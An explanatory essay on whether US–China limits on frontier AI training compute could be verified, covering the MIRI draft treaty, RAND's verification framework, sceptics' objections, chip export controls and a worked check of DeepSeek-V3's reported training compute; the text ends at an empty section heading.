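# Hidden compute and algorithmic efficiency: can limits on frontier AI be verified?

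## What would have to be verified under a limit on frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, most of which are built by companies in the United States and China. Some researchers want the two governments to agree to limit how far these systems advance, because they fear that stronger ones could help terrorists build weapons, upset the military balance between states or escape human control. Neither government would take the other's word for its compliance, so each would need a way to verify that the other was keeping to the agreement. Sceptics argue that no adequate way exists, because a state can hide data centres, smuggle chips and develop better algorithms in secret.

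The strength of that objection depends on what the agreement limits, because that determines what inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to find out. Most proposals limit compute, the computing power used to develop or run AI.

### Operations, chips and the case for counting them

A current AI model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set the parameters in a training run, in which computers feed the model data, compare its output with the desired output, and adjust each parameter to reduce the error, repeating the cycle many times. These steps are all arithmetic. One addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of FLOP it takes.

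Developers do this arithmetic on AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of such operations in parallel. The common yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which manages about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is any quantity of hardware with the same computing power, so one newer chip may count as several. The size of a run then follows from a simple product:

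total FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running time

An H100 runs roughly twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and real training jobs might achieve half of the maximum 8-bit speed, or about 990 trillion operations a second. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need a little over seven days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, a trillion trillion.

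An agreement could in principle limit what a finished model can do, which is closer to the danger than compute is. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. They would rather limit abilities, but they use compute as a stand-in because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

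Of the three main inputs to AI (chips, data and algorithms), only chips are physical objects. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this makes chips the easiest to put under verifiable controls. An algorithm, by contrast, can be stolen on a memory stick. Electricity is physical too, but factories and cities also use it, so inspectors can learn little about AI from a meter reading alone.

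Verification is also easier because few firms make the chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processors inside them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines this fabrication requires, and two or three companies dominate the specialized memory. Inspectors could in principle monitor production at a small number of factories. However, Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, which matters somewhat because China is one of the states under inspection.

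### One proposal in detail

The MIRI draft of November 2025 is among the strictest proposals. It sorts training runs by size, and its numbers are specific enough to test the sceptics' case against.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No duty to report | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
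| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | More than two years |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model that already exists | Ban | More than ten weeks |

The last row covers post-training, which is further training of a finished model. Developers have already released the parameters of many large models, and no treaty could withdraw them, so Scher and colleagues' limit is meant to stop anyone from improving them much. They also count operations at whichever numerical precision gives the higher total, so that a developer cannot halve the count by switching to 8-bit numbers.

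These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the threshold for the ban. The drafters deliberately set that threshold below the level at which they expected models trained with 2025 algorithms to be dangerous, which leaves some room for algorithms to improve. They describe all the numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise, and they concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

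A limit on operations is of little use if nobody knows where the chips are. The draft therefore requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100e to be in a facility that the state has declared and inspectors can visit. Chips count as one cluster if they share a building, have fast links between machines, or work together over a network. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state must submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and must update it every 90 days. It must also give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

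The limit of sixteen chips is a compromise, because a higher one would allow more unmonitored training and a lower one would be harder to enforce. Sixteen chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the limit by accident, and anyone who stayed below it would need two years to reach the banned size. The drafters already doubt how well this limit could be enforced. They judge that clusters of 100,000 chips would be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They call 1,000 unclear and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They report no test of these judgements.

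The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body under it would keep the registers and run the monitoring. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the number of operations. Inspectors from both countries would then have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. Both governments would also continue their own intelligence work and promise not to interfere with each other's national technical means, the satellites and other instruments a state uses to watch from a distance.

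The draft allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites outside the register, with access within 24 hours and a limit of 20 a year in any one country. These inspections require consensus in the Executive Council, so while the council has only two members, either government could veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a smaller weakness than it seems, because the other side would learn a good deal from a veto, and refusal to cooperate is often treated as a sign of guilt in arms control.

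### Four things to check

What would all these people be trying to establish? The clearest breakdown comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. States or companies declare their large clusters and what they do with them, and a verifier then has four tasks:

1. **Accurate reports.** The declared work is the work the chips really did. An operator who reports a permitted run of 5 × 10²² FLOP must not be using the report as cover for a different one.
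2. **Compliant models.** The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require. An operator may report honestly and still break the rules, for instance by using a training method that the treaty forbids.
3. **Full accounting.** Known data centres have no unreported uses. Half the chips might be doing the declared job while the rest do something else.
4. **No hidden compute.** No large cluster exists outside the declarations, and no large collection of chips in small, scattered groups does either.

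If all four hold, no violation on a large scale can have taken place. If any one fails, a cheat needs only that one. A state that wants to break the rules will pick the route on which it is least likely to get caught, so the regime as a whole is about as good as its weakest task. Suppose a verifier would catch 95 percent of violations on three of the tasks and 20 percent on the fourth: its real detection rate is close to 20 percent. (The rule is approximate, as Baker and colleagues note, because a cheat could also spread small violations over several tasks.)

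The RAND framework covers large-scale compute, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months, while the MIRI draft's ban begins at a much smaller scale. On the MIRI drafters' assumptions about chip speed, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days perform almost 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly forty times the ban's threshold. About 390 H100s could reach that threshold in a month, and they would cost around $12 million at 2025 prices. A verifier who could reliably find every cluster of several thousand chips would meet the framework's requirement but could still miss a breach of the draft.

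### Where the objections land

Hidden data centres and smuggled chips are both problems for the fourth task. A smuggled chip is of little use to a cheat in a declared facility, where it would appear in the inventory, but it is valuable for supplying an undeclared site.

The other three tasks are also difficult. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get around the technical checks on chips until much more research and engineering is done. But inspectors know where those checks take place and can see if the host obstructs them. They may not know where to look for hidden compute. The verifier must establish that there is none, and Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has something by showing it, but no single demonstration can prove it has nothing more.

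The objection about algorithms is different because it would hold even if a verifier completed all four tasks perfectly. Inspectors might know for certain that nobody has exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, but if better methods now achieve with 10²³ FLOP what used to take 10²⁴, the limit no longer holds back the capabilities it was meant to. The fault would lie in the choice to limit compute. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the two problems separately, and they doubt that any fixed compute limit could hold back dangerous capabilities indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest systems while governments prepare defences. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that might last decades, would also ban research that makes training more efficient, but such research is much harder to police than a data centre.

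Better algorithms also make hidden compute harder to rule out, because they reduce the operations needed to train a dangerous model and so the size of the cluster a violator has to hide.

### Perfect and effective verification

In arms control, the standard for a verifier is effective verification, which means detecting a significant violation early enough to respond to it. Small breaches may go undetected, and large ones may go undetected for a while, as long as the violator cannot gain a decisive advantage in the meantime. In 1988 the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, testified on the INF Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Harack and colleagues quote him as saying, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." He still defended the treaty because he judged that its layers of procedures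 made verification effective.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material a state would need to make one bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) also describes the agency's goal of "timely detection", which means inspecting often enough to notice a diversion before the state could finish a weapon, typically every one, three or twelve months depending on the material. For the most sensitive material at declared sites, the agency aims for a 90 percent chance of detection. Critics reply that modern enrichment is faster than these intervals allow for, so an inspection timetable can become outdated while the treaty stays the same.

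The agency's record looks different under the two standards. Its older safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb in secret before governments strengthened the system in the 1990s. By the standard of perfection, that is a failure. Yet according to Baker, in each of those cases the state gave up its secret programme or others discovered it before it produced a weapon, and the stronger system has had no known major failure. A perfectly concealed programme would not appear in this record, but the result is still decent for a method that sceptics at the time could fairly have said had many gaps.

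Applying the standard to AI requires deciding what counts as a significant quantity of compute. If the draft's ban is taken literally, any run above 10²⁴ FLOP is a significant violation. A violator could complete one in four months with about 100 H100s, so the verifier would have to search at a scale where the drafters themselves expect detection to be difficult. If danger begins only at 10²⁶ FLOP, a significant violation in the same time would take about 10,000 H100s, a cluster that the drafters think intelligence services could probably locate. Whether the same inspectors can verify the same treaty therefore depends on the size of the violation that matters.

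The drafters' low limit leaves a margin between the first breach and the first dangerous model, which gives a verifier time to detect violations and respond. If negotiators insist on catching every breach of the limit itself, they give up the benefit of that margin and set a test that the treaty will fail. It is better to set the limit low and judge verification by its ability to catch violations well above it, an approach that nuclear practice supports. This works only while the margin lasts, and better algorithms would shrink it.

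Sceptics are right that some chips would escape any register, but this rules out only perfect verification. To rule out effective verification, they would have to show that a covert project could gather enough chips, and run them for long enough, to build something dangerous before anyone found it and acted.

How much risk of missing a violation a government would accept depends partly on what it thinks is at stake. Harack and colleagues write that states waited decades to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, until they had worked out how to verify it, but agreed to a Biological Weapons Convention with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret cheating would seriously threaten them. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, even a small chance of missing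 a project large enough to build one is hard to accept. A government that expects cheating to give a rival a year's commercial lead could live with far looser checks.

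## Who says that an AI agreement with China cannot be verified, and on what grounds?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down, or "pace", the development of its most advanced systems. He wanted independent evaluators inside the AI companies and wrote that pacing development worldwide would require China's cooperation. According to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), he told CBS he hoped the United States and China would eventually put a speed limit on AI progress, though he expected this to be very difficult. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying the United States was ahead and "whoever wins AI, wins". China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering.

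David Sacks said on Laura Ingraham's Fox News programme on 16 September that the United States had no way to check whether China was honouring a commitment on AI. Sacks, a venture capitalist, co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House "AI czar" until May. He also said that China had already rejected a slowdown. Ronald Reagan used to describe his dealings with the Soviet Union with a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," Sacks said, and he warned against handing "the whole ball game to China".

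His stated reason was the contrast with the Cold War, when the United States could verify what its rival did. The Associated Press did not quote him explaining why AI should be harder to check than missiles. His other reasons for opposing a pause had little to do with verification. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he predicted that China would "race ahead" if American companies stopped. He did not object to a company slowing down on its own. In a post on X, reprinted in The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*, he told the laboratories that they needed nobody's permission to slow down.

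Sacks did not object to talks either. In May, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*, he cited the 2024 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping as a success. The two leaders agreed there to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, but the agreement was a declaration without inspections. Sacks seems willing to accept promises that nobody can check, as long as they don't require American developers to give anything up.

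When Xi visited Washington on 24 September, he and the US president agreed to keep talking about AI and to open a channel for incidents, but they made no arrangements for verification or enforcement (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The next exchange was due by November. The two countries still have no joint limit on AI to verify.

### Other sceptics and their reasons

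Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, explained why AI is harder to check than missiles, which Sacks did not. He told PBS that counting missiles and warheads is much easier than determining what an AI system can do, and that inspections and overflights worked better for weapons than they would for AI. Yet he concluded that the United States and China would need talks as serious, technical and sustained as those of the Cold War. He and Sacks agree about the difficulty but draw opposite conclusions about what to do.

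The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited government, came closer to Sacks's view. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, advised the administration to talk but sign nothing. R Street argues that counting a model's parameters is not useful, because the number does not track capability well, and that a research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. The naval treaties of the 1920s limited the tonnage of battleships, and R Street sees no equivalent of tonnage in AI.

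A compute limit is meant to supply that equivalent by counting operations and chips instead of parameters. R Street did not discuss whether inspectors could count operations or chips. Its point about research programmes is stronger, because a team working on better algorithms might look much the same whether or not a treaty allowed the work.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the most sweeping case against verification in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July paper for the National Institute for Public Policy. They call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary, for three reasons. First, the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could see. Second, countries compete in the running time of chips, the parameters of trained models, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg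 think inspectors could not check any of these and treaties could not cap them. Third, companies keep their models secret.

The legal brief example is true, but it is an objection to a treaty on how people use AI. A compute limit applies to the training run, before anyone drafts anything. The claim about chips and running time, if correct, would defeat a compute limit, but the paragraph that contains it cites no study of verification methods. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of that section. Secrecy is a real obstacle, though negotiators could reduce it by agreeing on what inspectors may see.

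Both papers rely on historical examples that are weaker than they look, because none shows inspectors looking for a violation and failing to find it. R Street cites Japan, which left the naval treaty system in 1934 and then built without restriction, but Japan left openly. It also cites the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which Moscow massively expanded after signing the 1972 convention banning such weapons. That convention had no verification protocol, so the case shows how a state can cheat when nobody is checking. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles, but they acknowledge that the other parties knew about the breaches and did not punish them. The nuclear record is a better guide, and there inspectors did miss secret facilities in several countries.

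Some opponents of a treaty object on grounds other than verification. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, in the Washington Free Beacon, mainly argues that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the non-proliferation treaty took effect, and that American power did more than the treaty to stop others. Trump's argument that the winner takes everything would count against even a perfectly verifiable deal.

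### Impossible, or not ready?

Jeremie Harris makes a weaker claim than Sacks. He co-founded Gladstone AI, a firm that wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government in 2024. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, a podcast interview, he predicts that a rogue AI system will eventually cause mass deaths and that Trump will then deal directly with Xi. Harris says the United States would have to make sure that China really stopped, and that "today we do not have the verification technology" to do that with confidence. He also calls a treaty a non-starter, but his reason is that the Senate would have to ratify it.

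In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026), two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, are similarly cautious. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and thinks it is not yet clear what is technically possible, but he calls verification tools essential and wants people to invest in them.

If Sacks means that verification is impossible, his critics need only show that some combination of methods would catch a significant violation in time. To answer Harris, they must also show that governments could have those methods working before they are needed, which depends partly on how quickly they can be built. If verification is impossible, there is also no reason to fund research on it, whereas Harris and his brother want the United States to start preparing enforcement tools now. For a deal signed in the autumn of 2026, though,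 both claims lead to much the same advice, which is not to rely on being able to catch cheating.

### The three objections as arguments

Sceptics usually mention hidden data centres, smuggled chips and better algorithms only in passing. None of the people above explains any of these objections step by step, so the versions below are reconstructions, made as strong as possible.

The argument from hidden data centres runs:

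1. A dangerous training run needs a cluster small enough to hide in a country as large as China.
2. Inspectors can visit only the places they know about or have some reason to suspect.
3. So China could carry out a banned run at a site that no inspector ever visits.

Whether a state could hide a cluster depends mostly on the cluster's size. Almost nobody doubts that it could hide a hundred chips, but people disagree about whether it could hide tens of thousands, which need a great deal of power and cooling.

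Inspectors might still learn that a hidden site exists without finding it, if they knew how many chips China had and noticed that some were missing from the declared sites. The argument from uncounted chips is meant to close off that route:

1. Inspectors can detect missing chips only if they have a good estimate of the total.
2. Smuggling and China's own production make the total uncertain.
3. The uncertainty is larger than the number of chips that a banned run needs.
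4. So every declared site could be in order while China trained a banned model on chips that appear in no register.

The third premise is the one to test. Inspectors need only a total whose error is smaller than the size of a dangerous cluster. Feith, whose Senate testimony is discussed below, cited an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute.

The argument from algorithms runs:

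1. A compute limit restrains AI only while developers need a lot of compute to build a dangerous system.
2. Better algorithms reduce the amount they need.
3. Researchers can develop such algorithms in an ordinary office, where neither satellites nor inspectors would notice.
4. So China could build a dangerous system without exceeding the limit, and honest inspectors would report that it had complied.

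This objection also applies to American companies, since they could do the same. How quickly the limit would fail depends on how fast algorithms improve and on how much compute researchers need to test their ideas.

Each of these arguments justifies refusing an agreement only if undetected cheating would bring a decisive gain. Sacks has made a version of that claim. In June, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, he put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". If he is right, the United States could lose its lead through a violation that goes unnoticed for a year, and a verifier would have to detect cheating within months. However, his estimate describes Chinese companies working openly with all the chips they can get. A secret project with fewer chips would probably move more slowly.

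### If compute cannot be counted, why control chips?

Many of the people in Washington who most distrust China also want to restrict the chips it can buy. The United States began limiting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* identifies "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling access to computing power, as one of the two main sources of those controls. Advocates of a compute limit start from the same idea.

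David Feith, a former National Security Council official, argued for tighter controls in *AI and the American Dream* (2026), his June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. He said that compute was likely to be the decisive factor in the AI competition and that China was short of it. He cited estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which count chips in equivalents of Nvidia's B300, a more powerful chip than the H100. The United States would produce about 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, and Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce between 62,000 and 160,000. Feith also supported the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require chipmakers to build in ways to detect when chips are diverted to forbidden countries.

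Anyone who uses such figures believes that compute matters and that outsiders can estimate a rival's supply of it, at least roughly, without the rival's help. Anyone who supports the bill believes that chipmakers can track their products to some useful degree. Feith did not contradict himself, because he was testifying about export controls and made no claim about verifying a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg come closer to contradicting themselves. They write that running time on chips is not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", but their preferred policy is to deny China chips, including "the chips already in the wild", which would be hard to do without keeping track of them. Sacks is less open to this criticism because he has resisted the harder line on China. In Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025), he called himself a "China hawk" while defending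 the administration against critics who wanted a tougher policy.

The hawks have a good reply, which is that a policy meant to slow a rival can tolerate leaks that could defeat a treaty. Feith comes close to saying this when he argues that China's smuggling and its complaints of shortage are signs that export controls are "biting". Suppose that China would buy a million H100-equivalents without controls, but gets 100,000 through smugglers with them. The controls have succeeded in cutting its purchases by 90%. Now suppose that the same 100,000 chips sit at an undeclared site under a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. At the speeds assumed earlier, they could finish a run of that size in about twelve days, and the treaty would have failed.

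Evasion would also hurt the United States more under a treaty than under export controls. American companies keep developing AI as fast as they can under export controls, so evasion only narrows their lead. Under a treaty, the United States would have stopped while China continued. This is R Street's main worry, and it gives a sceptic a consistent reason to support export controls and refuse a treaty, even though both depend on counting chips.

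Feith's own figures for Huawei's output are precise enough to show that China is far behind, but a treaty would need more precise ones to rule out a hidden cluster. The high estimate exceeds the low one by 98,000 chips, each more powerful than an H100, and about 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in four months.

But a hawk who makes this reply concedes that compute can be counted and is now arguing about the size of the error. Today's error is a poor guide to the error under a treaty. Feith describes American enforcement as drifting, and Dodge and Hochberg write that nobody polices the controls nearly rigorously enough. A treaty would add declared inventories, inspections and a Chinese duty to explain discrepancies. It would also give a government that wanted to cheat a much stronger reason to hide chips, so the error might not shrink as much as treaty advocates hope.

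### The case for verified limits

The most extensive proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders. In September he called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as reported in Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*. He pointed to the nuclear agreement that Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev reached in the 1980s. Sacks rejects this comparison, and the parts of Sanders's appeal that Common Dreams quotes do not explain how either government would check on the other.

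Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said a deal would be "like a one-page document", as quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. One page might be enough for a statement of principles, but a limit that inspectors can enforce has to define what a cluster is and how to count operations. Panda (2026) makes this point in *Trust, but P(verify)*, drawing on the history of nuclear arms control, where definitions and mechanics were tedious but critical. He also warns against planning for the worst case, which in practice would mean rejecting any system that a perfect cheat could beat.

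Wagman (2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, answers Sacks most directly in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She accepts that trust will not develop but argues that a pact could work without it, through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, if each side had enough confidence that the other was also constrained. She and Sacks therefore agree that a pact would depend entirely on verification, but they disagree about whether verification could be good enough.

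A column in The Korea Times, *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), rejects both trust and a package deal. It proposes instead that each government learn enough about the other's fears and safety work to keep suspicion from driving a race. This would need far less checking than a compute limit, but it would set no limits on AI development.

Most supporters of verified limits concede that the tools are not ready. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for the "tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, which do not yet exist. Panda wants the technical work to begin now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange among verification experts. Before the September summit, American officials similarly sought a joint working group of officials with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate.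 Jiang Tianjiao, an AI specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, thought agreement on such a group unlikely and said that it might take "some accident or crisis".

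## What did the dispute over DeepSeek's training compute show?

No government has yet tried to verify a limit on frontier AI, but in 2025 outsiders attempted something similar. Without access to any data centres, they tried to estimate how much compute the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used and how many chips it had. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in May 2023, had said that training a model close to the best American ones cost under $6 million. Some analysts suspected that it had far more chips than that figure implied.

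### The $5.576 million claim

The figure comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024). V3 is a language model, which learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. It computes as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

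DeepSeek counted its compute in GPU-hours, each equal to one AI chip running for one hour. The main stage of training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek estimated that renting the chips for the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours would have cost $5.576 million, assuming a price of $2 an hour. It stated that this figure left out earlier research and experiments on designs and data.

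Few people noticed these qualifications. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 works through a problem step by step before answering, and anyone could download it. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. Commentators in both countries argued that export controls had failed and that a developer no longer needed large numbers of American chips.

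### The estimate of 50,000 chips

On 31 January the research firm SemiAnalysis published a reply, *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). It compared the $6 million figure to taking one part of a product's bill of materials and calling it the cost of the whole product. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. The firm estimated DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

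The spending figure also covers 10,000 older A100s, so the full estimate comes to 60,000 chips:

| Chip | Estimated number | Could a Chinese firm buy it legally? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, until the controls of October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, when the estimate appeared |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

The total is easy to misread. Half of the chips are H20s, which are poor at training. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had "orders for many more H20's", so it is unclear how many of the 30,000 H20s it already had. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading, and the chips were in more than one place. Patel and colleagues were "confident" only that hardware spending was well above $500 million, which is less than a third of their headline figure.

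The evidence behind the estimate is harder to judge. Gregory Allen directs an AI programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In *DeepSeek*, his 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, he said that SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources. He repeated the breakdown but did not confirm it.

Meanwhile, people who heard "50,000 Hopper chips" repeated it as "50,000 H100s", which overstated the estimated number of H100s fivefold. Anthropic's Dario Amodei admitted in a footnote to *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that he had made this mistake in interviews. The mistake matters because DeepSeek could have bought most of the estimated Hopper chips legally, but could only have obtained 50,000 H100s by smuggling.

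The most useful distinction in the dispute, between the cost of one training run and total research spending, came from Amodei's January 2025 essay. He accepted $6 million as the cost of the run but objected to comparing it with everything American companies spend on research. He guessed that 50,000 Hopper chips would have cost on the order of $1 billion and were within a factor of two or three of what the main American developers had. On that estimate, DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from theirs. Amodei runs a competitor and was defending export controls, so he had an interest in the argument, but the distinction still holds.

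### Three quantities under one name

People who argued about DeepSeek's compute were often talking about different things.

| Quantity | Best public figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of V3's final run | 2.788 million GPU-hours, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | DeepSeek's own account, which outsiders can partly test |
| Total compute spent developing V3 | None | DeepSeek excluded it from its total |
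| Chips DeepSeek could use | About 50,000 Hopper chips and 10,000 A100s | One firm's estimate from anonymous sources |

The compute used for a final training run can be a small fraction of what a developer's chips could supply. If DeepSeek had 20,000 H800s and H100s, running them all year would supply 175 million GPU-hours, enough for V3's final run about 63 times over. DeepSeek could therefore have reported the run accurately and still have used twenty times as much compute on experiments.

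The cost of V3's hardware is another source of confusion, because it can reasonably mean either the purchase price or the rent. The SemiAnalysis total works out at about $27,000 a chip, so buying the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster would have cost about $55 million. Renting the cluster for the 57 days of the run costs a tenth of that.

A compute limit like the one in the MIRI draft treaty applies to the final training run, while a verifier looking for undeclared compute is concerned with the stock of chips. Neither check requires knowing how much money DeepSeek spent, which was the main subject of the public argument.

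### Does the reported run add up?

DeepSeek released V3's parameters, so outsiders can compare the number of operations training required with the number the chips could have performed.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it does not use them all at once. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that many of its parameters sit in separate sub-networks (the "experts") and each token passes through only a few of them. About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token. In training, the chips multiply each token's data by those parameters three times: once to make the prediction, and twice on the way back to work out how to correct the error. Each pass takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, which makes six operations in all:

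6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The other side of the comparison is the chips' capacity. Like an H100, an H800 peaks at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Over the 2.664 million GPU-hours of the main stage, that allows:

2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 990 trillion ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

So the run needed about 35 percent of the computation the chips could have done at their 16-bit peak, or 33 percent if the hours for the other two stages are included. A third is plausible because chips spend much of their time in training waiting for data from memory and from each other.

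The check would have failed if V3 had used all 671 billion parameters for every token. Training would then have taken about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times what the chips could have done in the reported hours, even at their higher 8-bit peak. The low training compute depends on the model's mixture-of-experts design, which anyone who downloads the model can confirm.

DeepSeek's other numbers are also consistent with each other. It reported using 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to 2.664 million GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. That would take 2,048 chips about 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that the main stage lasted less than two months.

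The software's design is further evidence that DeepSeek used H800s. In V3's cluster, chips in the same server could exchange data about three times as fast as chips in different servers. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and set aside some of every chip's processor cores just to move data. The analyst Ben Thompson argued that such measures make most sense for a developer whose chips have slow connections. Allen considered this strong evidence that DeepSeek could have trained V3 on H800s alone, though not that it owned no other chips.

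Amodei tested the claim another way, by asking whether V3's price was surprising. He estimated that better methods and hardware cut the cost of training a model of a given quality to about a quarter each year, and he judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind American models that were then roughly a year old. Together, these estimates would make it normal for V3 to cost about an eighth as much as those models, for example $5 million instead of $40 million. Amodei concluded that V3 was on the existing trend "at best". His inputs are rough guesses, but they suggest that V3's price can be explained without a hidden cluster.

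### What the check leaves open

Outsiders can confirm only one of the three numbers in the calculation, the size of the model, which is visible in the published parameters. The token count and GPU-hours come from DeepSeek, and as Amodei pointed out, the token count cannot be determined from the parameters. If DeepSeek had actually trained on 30 trillion tokens and used twice the GPU-hours it reported, the run would have taken 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the chips would still have run at 35 percent of peak speed. The check can therefore catch a developer who misreports one of these numbers, but not one who changes both in proportion.

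Even if the reported chip-hours are accurate, the number of operations could have been higher. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the H800's peak speed is twice its 16-bit peak, and it used only about a sixth of that 8-bit peak. At half the 8-bit peak, the speed that the MIRI drafters assume, the chips could have done nearly three times as many operations in the same hours.

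The check also covers only the run itself. DeepSeek reported that V3's training went smoothly and never had to return to an earlier saved version, but this doesn't show whether other runs had failed before it. The cost of the experiments is also unknown. Patel and colleagues wrote that a team spent several months developing one of V3's key ideas, a way to reduce the memory the model needs in use. The check cannot detect chips that were doing something else at the time, and a treaty violator would hide a second run on such chips.

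Observers also tried to infer the size of DeepSeek's chip stock from the speed of its service. Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025), in *DeepSeek Debrief*, noted that users of DeepSeek's own service waited many seconds for an answer to begin, while several other companies ran the same model with much shorter delays. They concluded that DeepSeek was crowding many users onto few chips to keep the rest for research. That may be right, but the service would also be slow if DeepSeek were simply short of chips.

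### R1 and DeepSeek's replies

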